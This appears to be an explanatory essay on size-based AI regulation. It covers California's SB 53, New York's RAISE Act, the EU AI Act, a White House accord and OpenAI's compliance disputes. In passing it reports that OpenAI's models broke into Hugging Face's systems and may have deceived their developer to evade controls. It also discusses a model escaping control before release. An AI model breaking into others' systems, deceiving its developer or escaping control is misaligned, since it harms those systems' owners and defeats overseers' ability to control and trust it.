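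#### Forethought's conclusion and the replies

Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. It thinks that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

One reply is that Forethought gives too little weight to the risk of losing control of AI. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and say that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who thought the chance was 50% might accept a large concentration of power to reduce that risk even modestly. But they would also have to believe that a single project would reduce it, and whether it would depends heavily on how China responded.

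Another reply is that the industry will end up with one project anyway, because training keeps getting more expensive or because the leader will use its own AI to pull far ahead. Forethought answers that high costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Forethought also suggests ways to limit a leader's advantage, such as requiring it to sell competitors access to models almost as good as its best.

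Mistral's objection applies even to a small group of developers. The company told Axios that there was a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", and proposed open-weight models as the remedy. Open weights let far more people examine a model, but they also make the agency's job harder, because anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model, and no regulator can track everyone who does.

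## Laws that set disclosure duties by company size

Since January 2026, California has required companies that train AI models with the most computing power to publish information about those models, and it requires much more from those with high revenue. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. These laws let states enforce some of the safety promises that developers have so far been free to weaken.

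### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) measures a company's size by training compute and revenue, not by staff, users or market value. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous calendar year.

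Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company trying to sell a model would probably publish nearly all of this anyway.

Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. With each release, the developer must summarise its assessments of these risks, the results and the role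 of outside evaluators. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This helps the state learn about models that have no outside users, but the summaries are confidential. Incident reports are confidential too, and the state's annual report on them will not name the companies.

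SB 53 doesn't require any developer to describe its training data or reveal how much compute it used. Most of the biggest developers disclose least about these subjects, so the law does little to fill the main gaps in their disclosure. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of any size to provide a summary of their training data.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines an incident narrowly. It covers deaths or injuries from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke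 into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, there were no known injuries and no sign of damage near a billion dollars. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if its models had deceived the company in the way the law describes, and whether they did is debatable.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports and give the employee monthly updates on any investigation. These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Contractors lost protection, including outside testers, who may be the only people outside the company to have seen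 an unreleased model. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation.

SB 53 sets fines only for large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its release report would be breaking the law but would not face a fine under it. Its employees could still sue if it punished them for whistleblowing.

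### How the revenue line rose to 500 million dollars

SB 53's revenue test was a late addition. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took 10^26 FLOP and more than 100 million dollars to train. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again with SB 53, which in early July 2025 had only a compute test. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the committee then added a revenue threshold of 100 million dollars to avoid burdening startups.

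By September, the revenue threshold for full duties was 500 million dollars. In a second analysis with the same title, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The September amendments also created the lighter set of duties for frontier developers below the threshold, so a developer earning 300 million dollars went from full duties to lighter ones, and a developer earning 50 million dollars went from no duties to lighter ones.

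The biggest developers were far above both revenue thresholds, but other changes helped them. The maximum fine fell from 10 million dollars to 1 million. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and they let developers send their assessments of internal risks to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. The public probably lost more from these changes than from the higher revenue threshold, because few companies with revenue between 100 and 500 million dollars can afford to train a frontier model.

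### Three invented developers

The table applies SB 53 to three imaginary companies, none of which has affiliates.

| | Startup | Established company | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year (dollars) | 40 million | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Compute for its largest model | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Status | Frontier developer | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
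| Basic report with each release | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ban on retaliation against covered employees | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety framework and risk summaries | No | No | Yes |
| Confidential reports on internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Anonymous channel for employees | No | No | Yes |
| Fines under SB 53 | No | No | Yes |

The startup is unusual because training its model costs about seven years of revenue. That is about 280 million dollars, assuming a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs 2 dollars an hour. Newer chips might reduce this, but the startup would still need rich backers. A company that can raise 280 million dollars for training can probably raise another 5 million for testing and reporting, so the argument that small developers cannot afford the fixed costs of safety work is weak in this case.

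The revenue test can also be slow to cover a fast-growing developer because it uses the previous year's revenue. Anthropic was already one of the leading developers in 2024. Judging by its later growth, it earned about 200 million dollars in the last quarter of that year, so its total for the year was probably not far from 500 million.

The established company has no duties under SB 53, however much it earns. IBM is a real example of a rich company training a small model. Its model in the 2025 Transparency Index reportedly cost about $10 million, which would have bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at the chip prices above, far below California's threshold.

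#### Affiliates

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue owns the startup outright. SB 53 also counts the revenue of anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The startup's revenue then counts as $2.04 billion, so it has all the duties of a large developer. This stops a big company from avoiding the law by moving its AI work into a low-revenue subsidiary.

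If the same company owns only 30% of the startup and does not control it, the startup keeps its lighter duties, no matter how much the investor has paid for its training. SB 53 does not define control, so it could be unclear whether a minority investor with special voting rights controls a startup.

The rule also counts an owner's revenue but not their wealth. A billionaire could pay for a small lab out of savings without making it a large developer, unless they controlled businesses with enough revenue.

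### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments in March 2026. The state has already opened a registration portal, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

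The first version of New York's RAISE Act counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than 100 million dollars in total on computing power for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That version also covered some cheaper models trained on a frontier model's output. The amended Act instead uses California's revenue threshold and lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from 10 million dollars to 1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

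The hypothetical startup spent 280 million dollars on training, so it would have been a large developer under the first version, but it is a small one under the amended Act. Spending on compute seems a better test than revenue for finding developers that can afford safety work and may have a dangerous model. Its main drawback is that outsiders would find it harder to check.

The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than SB 53 in some ways. All frontier developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Large developers must tell the state who owns them and pay a share of the cost of overseeing them. Private companies must list every owner of 5% or more, while publicly traded companies must list only owners of 50% or more. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the Act has no whistleblower protections but lets a state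 agency make detailed rules.

New York will also publish a list of the large developers that register, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The list could help outsiders, who often can't tell which companies count as large frontier developers. A large developer that fails to register faces a fine of 1,000 dollars a day, or 365,000 dollars a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for counting as large.

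Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and requires independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California considered requiring audits but decided against it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Federal policy could limit these laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that provided for possible lawsuits against states with "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it.

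### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. A startup and an established company that trained such models would therefore both have the Act's heavier duties, which include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

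The threshold is also more flexible than California's. Regulators can consider other evidence, such as a model's abilities, the size of its training dataset and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert regulators to risky models below the threshold.

The Act does not exempt small companies from these duties, but its preamble calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply. EU law generally defines these as companies with fewer than 250 staff and either at most 50 million euros in annual turnover or at most 43 million in assets. Headcount can therefore affect a developer's treatment in Europe, though not in California or New York.

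The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act, the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine their developers in August 2026. In the text adopted in 2024, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. OpenAI expects revenue of 35 billion dollars in 2026, and 3% of that would be about a billion dollars. The startup's maximum would be 15 million euros, more than a third of its annual revenue. The Act could therefore be harsher on a small developer than on a large one, although regulators would not have to impose the maximum.

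### The White House accord

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so it covers only the companies that agree to it. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

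All six companies are very large by market value, but Amazon and Microsoft are not among them, so size alone does not explain the list. Wang and colleagues found that voluntary promises to the White House have a mixed record. Outside auditors could make the new promises easier to check if the public learns what the auditors find.

| Rules | Who has the heaviest duties | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine |
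|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and 500 million dollars in revenue | In force since January 2026 | 1 million dollars per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same | Starts on 1 January 2027 | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that regulators designate | Duties since August 2025; fines scheduled from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
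| White House accord | Companies that sign | First deadline on 31 December 2026 | None |

### Arguments for size thresholds

Supporters of SB 53's revenue threshold mostly point to what developers can afford. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the threshold puts stricter duties on better-resourced developers while keeping a baseline for all frontier developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the bill's thresholds as covering the largest developers without burdening smaller companies or less capable systems. Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed the bill.

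The revenue threshold may also protect competition. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* criticises the threshold but concedes that exempting small companies could keep the law from protecting established developers against new competitors. This partly answers Howard's objection that regulating advanced AI would entrench a few companies.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argue that regulation should focus on companies more than on individual models. They suggest choosing which companies to regulate by measures such as spending on AI research and development. A company-wide rule suits problems like weak security or careless internal use, which can involve several models. A spending test would be more likely than a revenue test to cover the hypothetical startup.

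### Arguments against size thresholds

The main objection in *More on SB 53* is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue, so a startup's model is no safer than an equally capable one from a large company. A defender of the revenue threshold could reply that the large company's model will probably have more users and therefore more chances to cause harm. This reply is good for harms that grow with use, but much weaker for biological weapons, where one malicious user might be enough, and for a model that escapes its developer's control before release.

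Legislators conceded part of this objection in SB 53. The law includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. The essay therefore advises small developers to plan for the exemption to narrow or disappear.

The essay also warns of cliff effects, in which companies limit their growth to stay below a threshold, and gives the example of a French threshold of 50 employees. Cliff effects are probably a minor problem when the threshold is 500 million dollars in revenue. If full compliance cost 5 million dollars a year, crossing the threshold would cost a developer about 1% of its revenue, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid that. Outsourcing seems a more realistic way around the law. A large company could pay an independent startup to train a model for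 it, and the startup would have only the lighter duties.

Another complaint is that SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, even if little of it comes from AI. According to the essay, about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. But the compute test excludes nearly all of them, and the essay itself predicts that companies outside the AI industry will license models instead of training their own.

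*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics because they could miss small but influential developers such as DeepSeek. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this warning when they asked legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size".

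DeepSeek is a poor example for this purpose, though. Its V3 model, the basis for the R1 model that made the company famous, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold. SB 53 would therefore not have covered V3 even without a revenue test. To cover such a model, legislators would have had to lower the compute threshold or base coverage on what models can do.

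California may still change which companies SB 53 covers. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law. A test based on a model's abilities would track its danger more closely than revenue or compute does. But a developer knows last year's revenue and can plan its training compute, whereas it may not know what a model can do until after training.

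### Compliance in 2026

The clearest public allegations of SB 53 violations concern OpenAI. In May 2026, the company published the safety framework that the law requires, which said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including cyberattacks and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-5.6, in preview and final versions, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that had supported SB 53, alleges at least three violations.

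OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the older policy does not cover loss of control, so those assessments cannot fully replace the missing tiers. Neither a court nor the state has publicly ruled on the dispute.

If the state proved three violations and a court imposed the maximum fine for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million, about what it earned every 40 minutes on average in the third quarter of 2026. The embarrassment would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

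The dispute also shows a weakness in the law's design. Developers must follow frameworks that they write themselves, so specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. OpenAI faces these allegations because it promised a rating in each of four categories. If it had promised only to consider such risks appropriately, the Midas Project would have had much weaker grounds for complaint. Large developers may respond by making their frameworks less precise, which would leave the public with less information.

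California is also investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September and said the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws. Any resulting case need not rely on SB 53, because the state, like the Federal Trade Commission, can use consumer protection laws that have no revenue threshold.

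These cases cannot show whether smaller frontier developers comply better. The state cannot fine such developers under SB 53, so it has less reason to investigate them. Watchdogs also have no safety framework to compare their conduct with. Unless a startup discloses its training compute, outsiders may not know that the law applies to it.
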